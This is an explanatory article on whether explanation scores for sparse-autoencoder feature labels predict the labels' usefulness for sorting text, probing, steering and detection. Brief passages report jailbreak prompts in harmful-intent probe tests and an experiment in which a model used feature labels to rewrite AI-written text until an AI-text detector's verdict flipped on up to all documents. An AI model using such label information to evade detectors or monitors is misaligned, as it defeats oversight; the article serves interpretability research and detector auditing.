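# Do high explanation scores predict whether feature labels are useful?

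## Feature labels, their scores and their uses

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of one part of a language model's internal activity. (A language model is an AI system that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.) Researchers who study models' internals now produce millions of these labels, usually by having a second language model write them. Each label then receives an explanation score, which measures how well the label predicts when the part it describes is active. These scores take little computation and are easy to tabulate. It is less clear whether a label with a high score is useful, and the answer depends a good deal on the score and the use.

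### Features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token in a text. Early work looked for meaning in single entries of these lists, called neurons, and mostly did not find it, because one neuron will respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. According to the version in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so long as each feature is active only rarely. A feature is then a direction in the space of the model's activity, usually spread over many neurons, that researchers treat as representing one thing. The same labelling methods work on directions and on single neurons, so "feature" can mean either, and some papers use the term "latent" instead.

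A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network for finding such directions. Researchers train it to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few parts out of a very large stock. In a lightly simplified form of the notation in Zhang and Wang (2026), *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the activity $x$ at one token becomes

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

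Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, ReLU turns negative values into zero, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to the feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's copy of $x$. Training sets all the other quantities, and the standard objective, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i} f_i(x)$$

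The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises activity, so that nearly every feature is zero on any given token. The set of $m$ features is the SAE's dictionary. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with dictionaries of up to 262,000 features, with a few dozen active at a time.

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. Researchers hope people will recognise what those features represent, but the objective doesn't reward this, so someone has to check. One feature on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, is active on 0.033% of tokens and makes the model more likely to produce words such as "neurons", "cortex" and "synaptic". Its two machine-written labels are "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics".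 Both seem fair, but they differ slightly in meaning, and settling such differences by hand is impractical with a hundred thousand features in a dictionary.

### From activating texts to a label

The method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, kept the twenty on which it was most active. They showed these to GPT-4, the explainer, with the neuron's activity at each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Most of the results were poor. According to OpenAI's own summary, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in three hundred, got a label that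 scored 0.8 or more.

SAE features did better. Paulo and colleagues built the pipeline that much later work follows. They ran the model over ten million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, they took forty passages of 32 tokens, put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and listed each active token's activation strength after the passage. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then wrote one concise description of the feature. At their prices, labeling a million features would cost about $200.

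The choice of passages affects the label. An explainer that sees only the strongest examples tends to write a clear label that misses the weaker ones, while one that sees examples from the whole range sometimes writes a label too vague to use. Methods now commonly combine the two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range. Two different models each write labels and test the other's on articles that the explainer has not seen.

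### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. A further model, the simulator, receives the label and a text, but not the feature's true activity, and predicts how active the feature is at each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the true values $a_t$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

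The sum runs over the pooled tokens of all the test texts, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) notes of OpenAI's released code. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores 0. Scale does not affect the score, so a simulator whose predictions are all twice too large scores the same as one whose predictions are the right size. The test texts usually combine those that activate the feature most with others drawn at random, because random texts alone would contain hardly any activity to predict.

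Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of what matters about an SAE feature. Such a feature is at zero almost everywhere, so a predictor that knows only whether it is on or off already accounts for most of the variation. On this view a label ought to work as a classifier that separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not, and they proposed four tests of that kind, among them detection and fuzzing. In detection, a scorer model reads the label and a shuffled batch of texts, and returns one or zero for each. In fuzzing, the texts carry marks around some tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. On an activating text the marks sit where the feature is active; on the others they sit on tokens where it is not. One formula, balanced accuracy, serves for both:

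$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating texts judged yes}+\text{share of other texts judged no}\big)$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues use a hundred activating and a hundred non-activating texts, so balanced accuracy equals the share of correct answers. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, also reports the share correct. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the chance that the scorer ranks an activating text above a non-activating one, so two papers' "detection scores" may not measure the same quantity. Detection is also much cheaper than simulation, at an estimated $588 against $3,600 for 100,000 features with the same scorer.

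EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The following example of detection uses two imperfect labels for this feature, one too broad ("the word 'stop'") and one too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"), and ten invented texts.

| Text | Feature active? | Answer from the broad label | Answer from the narrow label |
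|---|---|---|---|
| They don't stop for lunch. | yes | yes | yes |
| We don't stop until Friday. | yes | yes | yes |
| Don't stop reading here. | yes | yes | yes |
| The tap won't stop dripping. | yes | yes | no |
| She won't stop calling. | yes | yes | no |
| The bus stop is closed. | no | yes | no |
| Stop at the next light. | no | yes | no |
| He opened the window. | no | no | no |
| Prices rose in March. | no | no | no |
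| The committee met twice. | no | no | no |

The broad label correctly classifies all five activating texts and three of the five others, for a detection score of ½(1 + 0.6) = 0.8. The narrow label also scores 0.8, with three of the five activating texts and all five others correct. The broad label's errors are all false alarms and the narrow label's are all misses, so someone who wants to find every instance should prefer the broad label. The narrow label is better for someone who must avoid false alarms.

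Fuzzing breaks the tie in favour of the broad label. Suppose the marks fall on "stop" in the five activating texts, on "closed" in the sentence about the bus and on "light" in the one about driving. The broad label then produces ten correct answers, because no inactive text has "stop" marked, while the narrow label stays at 0.8. The broad label also scores higher in simulation, 0.82 to 0.76, if each word counts as a token and activity is either on or off.

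The detection score depends heavily on the choice of inactive texts. Most texts drawn at random do not contain the word "stop", and with five such texts the broad label would get a perfect score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds as many as fifty harder texts per feature, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

### How far the scores agree

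Paulo and colleagues computed the scores for the same 800 labels, all from a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The rank correlation was 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between simulation and detection. Fuzzing therefore correlated more strongly with each of the other two scores than they did with each other. When a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran the simulation on a subset of 100 features, the simulation scores' correlation with both other scores rose a little, but the gap between the two correlations stayed wide (0.75 for fuzzing, 0.38 for detection).

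A label scores well in simulation and fuzzing if it picks out the right token, but in detection it only has to pick out the right sort of passage. One feature in the study is active on words like "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…", and its label describes verbs that tie a subject to further information, often in formal or descriptive writing. The label scores 0.9 in fuzzing, where the scorer can check the marked word against the label. Detection doesn't mark the word, and nearly any passage might contain such a verb, so the score falls to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, because the simulator has to work out which part of the address the feature is active on.

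People rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. These correlations do not decisively single out one of the three scores. The raters judged fit without using the labels for any task.

The tests' scales also differ. For labels by Llama 70B, the median score was 0.76 in fuzzing, 0.74 in detection and 0.29 in simulation. A score of 0.5 is well above the median in simulation but no better than chance in detection, so a high score is meaningful only if the test is named.

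### What people want labels for

Sharkey and colleagues observe that a description of a model's component can cover what activates it or what effects it has, and preferably covers both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sharply distinguishes two claims a label can make. One is that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. The other is that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, so that changing the neuron would change what the model does with the concept. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only the claim about texts, though Paulo and colleagues also devised an intervention score for effects. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" fits whether the neuron prepares the model to capitalise the next word or counts sentences.

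Some uses also require knowing what a feature means for a particular behaviour. For example, a feature can be active on apologies and make them more likely, but it may still be unclear whether the feature is related to the model hiding a mistake in a given conversation.

| Use | What someone does with the label | What the label has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting text | Picks features by label and takes their activity as a sign that a text contains something | When the feature is active |
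| Steering | Picks a feature by label and strengthens or weakens it in the running model to shift the output | What the feature causes |
| Reading a circuit | Reads the labels of a set of connected features to work out how they jointly produce a behaviour | When each feature is active, and what it causes in the case at hand |
| Removing an unwanted cue | Switches off features whose labels name something the model should not rely on | What the feature responds to, what switching it off will do, and whether the task needs it |
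| Auditing | Searches for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend or do not know of | What the feature means for that behaviour |

Sorting text is the use closest to what the scores measure. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study in which researchers fitted a simple classifier on top of labelled features, and the feature labelled "professional sports teams" contributed heavily to classifying news articles as sports. To interpret that result, a person only needs the label to be right about which inputs activate the feature. Steering depends instead on how the feature affects the model's output. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, including harmless ones, and counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A label that identified every refusal in a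 set of transcripts would still be useless for this if strengthening its feature did not cause refusals.

Some recent work scores the parts of a label separately. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) writes three statements for each feature, on its input, its output and its function. Over 100 features, the input statements scored 91.4% and the output statements 66.7%. The two tests differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but averaging them would hide the lower output score, which someone planning to steer the model would want to know.

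### Comparing labels, features and dictionaries

The claim that better scores go with more useful labels can be about labels, features or dictionaries. In all three cases, usefulness is how much better a person or an AI agent does a stated task with the labels than without them. Each version of the claim needs different evidence.

Paulo and colleagues compare two labels for one feature, which is active on "buffer" and similar words. An explainer given only the strongest examples described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. An explainer given examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the name Buffy. The wider label scored 0.93 in detection and the narrower one 0.74, with a similar gap in fuzzing. Because both labels describe the same feature, the difference in scores comes entirely from the wording. An experimenter could test whether the better-scoring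 label is also more useful by keeping the feature and task fixed, swapping the labels, and comparing performance on the task.

When scores are compared across features, they reflect both the quality of the label and how easy the feature is to describe. Any competent explainer will get a near-perfect score for a feature that is active on a single word. OpenAI remarked that most of the neurons whose labels scored above 0.8 were "not very interesting". Someone investigating dishonesty might have one feature for the word "Tuesday", with a score of 0.99, and another for evasive answers, with a score of 0.70. Raising the second label's score to 0.80 might help the investigation a great deal, but choosing features by score would select "Tuesday". So a higher score could indicate a better label for a given feature, even if scores are a bad guide to which feature to pick. Van der Ben and colleagues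 point out that steering and circuit work both depend on picking particular features, and that the ten or twenty top scorers can change almost completely with the sample of texts.

Someone who needs one feature for a particular job learns little from a dictionary's median score. In the Paulo study, the median detection score was 0.74 for the dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.70 for one of 16,000 on the same model. But the middle half of the larger dictionary's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, a much wider spread than the gap between the medians. A plain average also counts every feature equally, although some are active far more often than others. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. Bad labels on those ten features would barely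 change a dictionary's average score but would mislead readers on many texts.

One dictionary can also be more useful than another because it contains a feature the other lacks. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general web text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had one. The chat dictionary is therefore the better choice for studying refusals, even if its labels score somewhat lower on average.

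## Using labels to flag and sort text

A monitor can flag any message that activates a feature labeled "requests for medical advice", and an analyst can count how many messages in a collection activate it. Of all the uses of labels, sorting text this way is the closest to what the scores measure, so high scores should be most likely to predict usefulness here.

### High-scoring labels on new texts

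*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL. The researchers counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of them at random. They made two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that the label covered and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on it. For the second, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them.

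On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that its label covered (the label's precision), and the label covered 50% of the words on which the neuron was active (its recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when labels were paired with random neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Anyone using such neurons to sort text would miss about a third of the relevant words, and about half of the words they flagged would be irrelevant.

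The paper explains with an invented case how a label can score so well and be so inaccurate. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. The label's mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in a random text. If a share $p$ of texts contain it, the chance of that is

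$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the label's mistake is 0.5%, so the label almost always gets a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong. Test sentences written from the label would expose the mistake at once, because about half of them would contain "2001".

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This looks damning, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation of $r$ over all neurons shrinks to

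$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

in a sample whose scores have only a fraction $u$ of the full spread. A healthy correlation of 0.6 would drop to 0.15 if the sample had a fifth of the spread. The observed figure is lower still, though with 300 neurons chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.1. The result is good evidence that a label scoring 0.95 is no safer than one scoring 0.82. Whether labels scoring 0.8 are better than labels scoring 0.3 is a different question, and answering it would take neurons from the whole scale.

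Some labels are also too vague to check. More than 30% of the labels in the GPT-2 XL set contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That could cover all Italian food or just pizza ingredients.

### Rare features and the texts they miss

Those results were for neurons, and SAE features usually get better labels. But a second problem affects any rare feature, even if its label has an excellent detection score. Detection tests typically use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, while in ordinary use a feature might be active on one text in a thousand. Suppose a label matches 95% of the texts that activate its feature and 5% of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. In 100,000 ordinary texts, that gives these counts:

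| | Label matches | Label does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

When the feature is active, the text matches the label 95% of the time. But the feature is active on only 95 of the 5,090 texts that match the label, or about 2%. A text on which it is inactive is therefore almost as likely to match the label as a text picked at random (5.0% compared with 5.1%). Someone who uses a "harmful requests" feature like this one to flag messages can take the flags seriously, but can't assume the other messages are safe.

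Some of the 4,995 matches may be the scorer model's mistakes, in which case the feature misses fewer relevant texts than the table shows. The test can't settle this because it uses only a hundred inactive texts. For even half of the matching texts to activate the feature, the label would have to match fewer than one in a thousand inactive texts, and a sample of a hundred is too small to measure a rate that low.

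### Broad labels and patchy features

When a text matches a feature's label but doesn't activate the feature, either the label is too broad or the feature is patchy, meaning it activates on some texts but not on others just like them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two causes by not using the label. They showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts that activate a feature and had it write ten more of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

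Average sensitivity was around 0.86 in a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was 0.24. To check that the new texts were fair tests, people compared some that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

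About 6% of the high-scoring features are patchy, and the true share may be higher because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that need a long context. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of patchiness is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive on texts about algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature is active instead.

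Overly broad labels seem to be the more common problem. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write texts from a feature's label alone and measured how often the texts activated the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels had a success rate of 16% to 38%, depending on the model and layer. For the same features, labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19% to 56%, and labels from an explainer trained on this kind of feedback reached 27% to 58%. One default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text about HTML buttons written from it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's label named the Dart programming language, and a text written from that label activated the feature strongly.

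The two studies used different dictionaries and measures, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, new texts activated the feature far more often when the writer worked from examples than from a label. Tian and colleagues similarly found in early trials that adding a machine-written label to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

### Classifiers built from features

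People can also train a classifier on several features instead of relying on one. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as picking out front-page headlines or happy tweets. Ordinary probes used the activity of Gemma 2 9B directly, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

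The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on fresh texts. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some training answers were wrong.

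Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025 on one practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Their hardest test used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on these new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed.

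The researchers in these comparisons chose the probes' features by activity, not by label, so even perfect labels would not have changed the results. But the results do limit what labels can achieve. If no small group of features tracks harmful intent, reading the labels will not turn up a reliable detector, however well they score. A dictionary may also be missing many features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data, where those features are known.

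Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a comment on the DeepMind report that such experiments don't test how well SAEs represent concepts. Marks argued that even a flawless dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier that relies on a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that relies on many. Marks thinks having people keep or exclude features based on what the features mean is a fair test of interpretability. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can detect it and SAEs can't.

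Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of the test that Marks prefers, using models instead of people. On three tasks where SAE probes did poorly on unfamiliar texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the eight leading features and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by how relevant their labels sounded. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a text with the property above one without it. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUC on the unfamiliar texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight features. The labels helped a little, but the gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC caused by the unfamiliar texts.

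One task was to spot the phrase "living room", and the unfamiliar texts were French translations. The top feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, because it is not active on the French phrase at all. The label would score highly in a detection test on English texts, but it does not indicate that the feature depends on the language.

The opposite mistake also occurred. One feature detected places in Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

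### Comparing collections of text

An analyst who wants to know how two collections of text differ can tolerate more errors. Suppose 40% of one collection and 20% of the other have some property, and a feature is active on only 30% of the texts that have it. The feature is then active on 12% of the first collection and 6% of the second. Both figures are too low, but they still show that the property is twice as common in the first collection. This works only if the feature misses the same share in both collections, so the living-room feature would badly mislead someone comparing English texts with French ones.

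Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 features were active in each. They then listed the features whose frequency differed most between collections. They tested this method on collections with known differences, using film descriptions of different genres and model answers in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five labels with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

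They also compared recent chat models' answers to the same prompts. For example, the features suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models do, and a judge model that read the answers found a difference of 20 percentage points. On average, the differences found with features were larger than those a language model proposed after reading pairs of answers, and they cost between an eighth and half as much to find.

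The existing labels were not good enough for this, so Jiang and colleagues wrote new ones for the 200 features with the largest differences before another model summarised them. The judge model then checked each proposed difference against the answers. Because of this check, a label only has to suggest what to look for, and a bad one wastes some effort but does not lead to a false conclusion.

Features can also reveal flaws in a dataset. Using SAE probes, Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before the main comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to separate AI-written from human text, but traced its success to the last character, since the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it over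 a large corpus and seeing that punctuation activated it most. SAEs save work here mainly because the labels already exist, while researchers have to interpret an ordinary probe from scratch.

### Detectors that give reasons

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors of AI-written text and, in one version, kept only features whose labels had explanation scores above 0.7. Their score is the rank correlation between a feature's true strength in 50 documents and the strength a model predicts from its label, so 0.7 does not mean the same here as in a detection test. The detectors add up the weighted activity of many features, so a person who disputes a verdict can see which features contributed most and read their labels.

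The filter's effect on accuracy depended on the SAE. With public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, as released, the filter lowered F1 on a held-out test set from 88.9 to 80.9 (out of 100), and lowered the share of AI texts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from 81.8% to 61.3%. With SAEs trained further on texts from the task, F1 was 92.2 with or without the filter.

To test whether the labels were accurate, the researchers gave a Gemini model one label at a time and had it rewrite documents to remove only what the label described. If a label is accurate, removing a feature that contributes a lot to the verdict should change the verdict a lot. The table shows the rank correlation between each feature's contribution and the resulting change in the verdict.

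| Texts | SAE | All features | Labels above 0.7 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | As released | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | Trained further | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Mixed | Trained further, on a model tuned to detect AI text | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Peer reviews | As released | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Peer reviews | Trained further | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews | Trained further, on a model tuned to detect AI text | 0.69 | 0.80 |

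The correlation rose in all six cases, which is some of the better evidence that a score threshold is worth having. However, most of the gains were modest, and a second measure, the share of features whose removal moved the verdict in the expected direction, was less consistent. With the SAEs used as released, that share fell slightly under the filter on both kinds of text. The filter also changes which features the detector contains, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better wording.

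In another experiment, a model tried to make AI-written documents sound more human, which changed the detector's verdict on at most 8.7% of them. When the model also received the labels of the active features and their contributions, and repeated the process three times, it changed the verdict on between 60% and 100%. The labels clearly contained information about what the detector was responding to, though some of the gain came from the repetition.

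Reading the labels can also show that a detector relies on something questionable. One feature in the peer-review detector responds to "double colons following bolded markdown section headers" and appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Someone running the detector can decide whether to count this formatting as evidence. But even after filtering, many labels remain too broad. When Dugan and colleagues informally turned some into exact search patterns, about half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest matched too much text to varying degrees.

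### Making labels worse on purpose

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much labels matter in a practical task by keeping the features and damaging the labels. The task is to write training data for a classifier of toxic requests. GPT-4o-mini summarises each feature from the ten passages that activate it most and classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to toxicity. The system then lists the 214 relevant features that are active in a reference collection but absent from the current training data. A model writes new examples from each feature's summary, and the system keeps those that activate the feature. Coverage is the share of the 214 features that are active somewhere in the new data.

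| Damage | Overlap with original list of features | Coverage | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.8% | 62.6 |
| 20% of summaries cut short | 100% | 79.0% | 61.8 |
| 20% of summaries replaced with another feature's | 100% | 70.6% | 58.9 |
| 20% of relevance judgements reversed | 66.5% | 72.9% | 59.7 |

Bad summaries left the list of features unchanged because the list depends on the relevance judgements, which Li and colleagues damaged separately. They did harm at the next step, when the model wrote examples from the wrong description. Replacing a fifth of the summaries would affect about 43 of the 214 features, and coverage fell by 24. The loss would probably have been larger in a system that didn't check every new example against the feature.

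The effect on the finished classifier is less certain. Its score (the area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100) fell by 3.7 points with the replaced summaries, but the score with the original summaries has a spread of ±4.4. Replacing a summary with one for an unrelated feature is also a much bigger change than the difference between a label that scores 0.75 and one that scores 0.85. Cutting summaries short is closer to that difference, and it lowered coverage by less than three points.

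## Why knowing what activates a feature does not settle what it does

People can use a feature to sort text without changing the model, but to steer the model or remove an unwanted cue, they have to change the feature's value. Explanation scores do not measure the effects of that change, although what activates a feature is sometimes related to what it does.

### Encoded and used information

A model encodes a piece of information if someone could recover it from the model's activity, for example with a probe. The model uses the information if changing the activity that encodes it would change the output. Suppose a model adds up the prices in a customer's message. Its activity probably also encodes whether the message is polite. But if changing the politeness feature doesn't change the total, the model does not use politeness for addition. It might still use politeness to set the tone of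 its reply, so whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on the task.

Researchers who work with probes ran into this problem before SAEs became a common tool for studying language models. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used a method called amnesic probing, in which they removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model then behaved. A probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered for the task (described in Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Decodability is Not Causality*).

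### Two features with the same score

A toy model shows how the same thing can happen with labels. Suppose the activity at some layer consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each is a feature. Both are active on requests for refunds, always with the same strength $X$, so the activity on any text is $(X, X)$. The later layers compute how strongly the model apologises, and this depends on the second feature alone:

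$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_2$$

An explainer model gets the same passages and activation strengths for both features, so nothing in its input justifies different labels. If both get the label "requests for refunds", they also get the same simulation, detection and fuzzing scores. But raising $x_2$ by 1 raises the output by 1, while raising $x_1$ by 1 does nothing. Someone who plotted apologies against $x_1$ would find a perfect straight line with a slope of 1, and would wrongly expect steering with $x_1$ to work.

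The example, without the refunds, comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. A small extension shows how little the texts settle. Suppose the later layers instead compute

$$F_s(x_1,x_2)=x_2+s\,(x_1-x_2)$$

The two features are equal on every natural text, so the last term is zero and the output is the same for any value of $s$. But raising only the first feature by 1 changes the output by $s$, and raising only the second by 1 changes it by $1-s$. With $s=1$, only the first feature affects the output, and with $s=-3$, strengthening the first feature makes the model apologise less. We can still tell from the texts that raising both features together by 1 raises the output by 1.

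A real SAE would probably merge two features that are always active together, because using one feature that points along the diagonal reduces the sparsity penalty. The toy case is therefore extreme, but a milder version arises whenever a feature tends to be active alongside something else in the model that an edit to the feature leaves unchanged.

### What natural texts leave open

Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $H$ be the model's activity at the layer where the SAE sits and $F(H)$ the output, which in their experiments is the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activity. To a first approximation, its average effect is

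$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ is the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activity. The paper calls $\alpha$ the attribution of the intervention.

Now let $V$ be the set of directions in which the activity varies from one natural text to another, including all their combinations. In the toy model, $V$ is the diagonal. Take any direction $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$, let $x_0$ be the activity on some natural text, and define a second output function:

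$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_0)$$

On natural texts the added term is always zero, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ give the same outputs, and any correlation or probe computed from those texts is also the same. But the gradient of $F_\zeta$ differs from that of $F$ by $\zeta$, so the attribution becomes $\alpha(\Delta)+\bar{u}\cdot\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar{u}$ lies outside $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to give the attribution any real value.

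Natural texts show how the output changes along the directions in which the model's activity varies across those texts. If an edit pushes the activity in some other direction, the texts don't determine the size or sign of its effect.

The proof assumes that the output depends on the activity at the SAE's layer through a fixed, smooth function that does not grow too fast, and that the activity, gradients and edits have finite variance. It also assumes that the researcher adds the edit at that layer and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and that the quantity recorded on natural texts is the output that the edit acts on, apart from rescaling and noise that averages to zero. The most substantial assumption is that, for all anyone knows in advance, the later layers could compute $F$ plus any linear term. Someone with independent reasons to rule out such functions could learn more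 from the same texts.

The result also applies only if the edit leaves $V$. In the experiments it nearly always did: for the typical feature, over 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside. This is not very surprising, because the researchers compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can vary in at most ten directions, while the activity has at least 768 dimensions per token. A large and varied enough collection of texts might cover every direction, and the theorem would then not apply. It is best read as a warning about the limited evidence people usually have. Anyone who has the model itself can get the missing information for each prompt from a single backward pass (the calculation used in training to obtain gradients).

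### Why the argument covers label scores

The paper's experiments concern discovery statistics, which researchers use to find features connected with a behaviour. Examples are the correlation between a feature's activity and the output, the difference in average activity between two classes, and a probe's coefficient. The experiments did not test labels or explanation scores.

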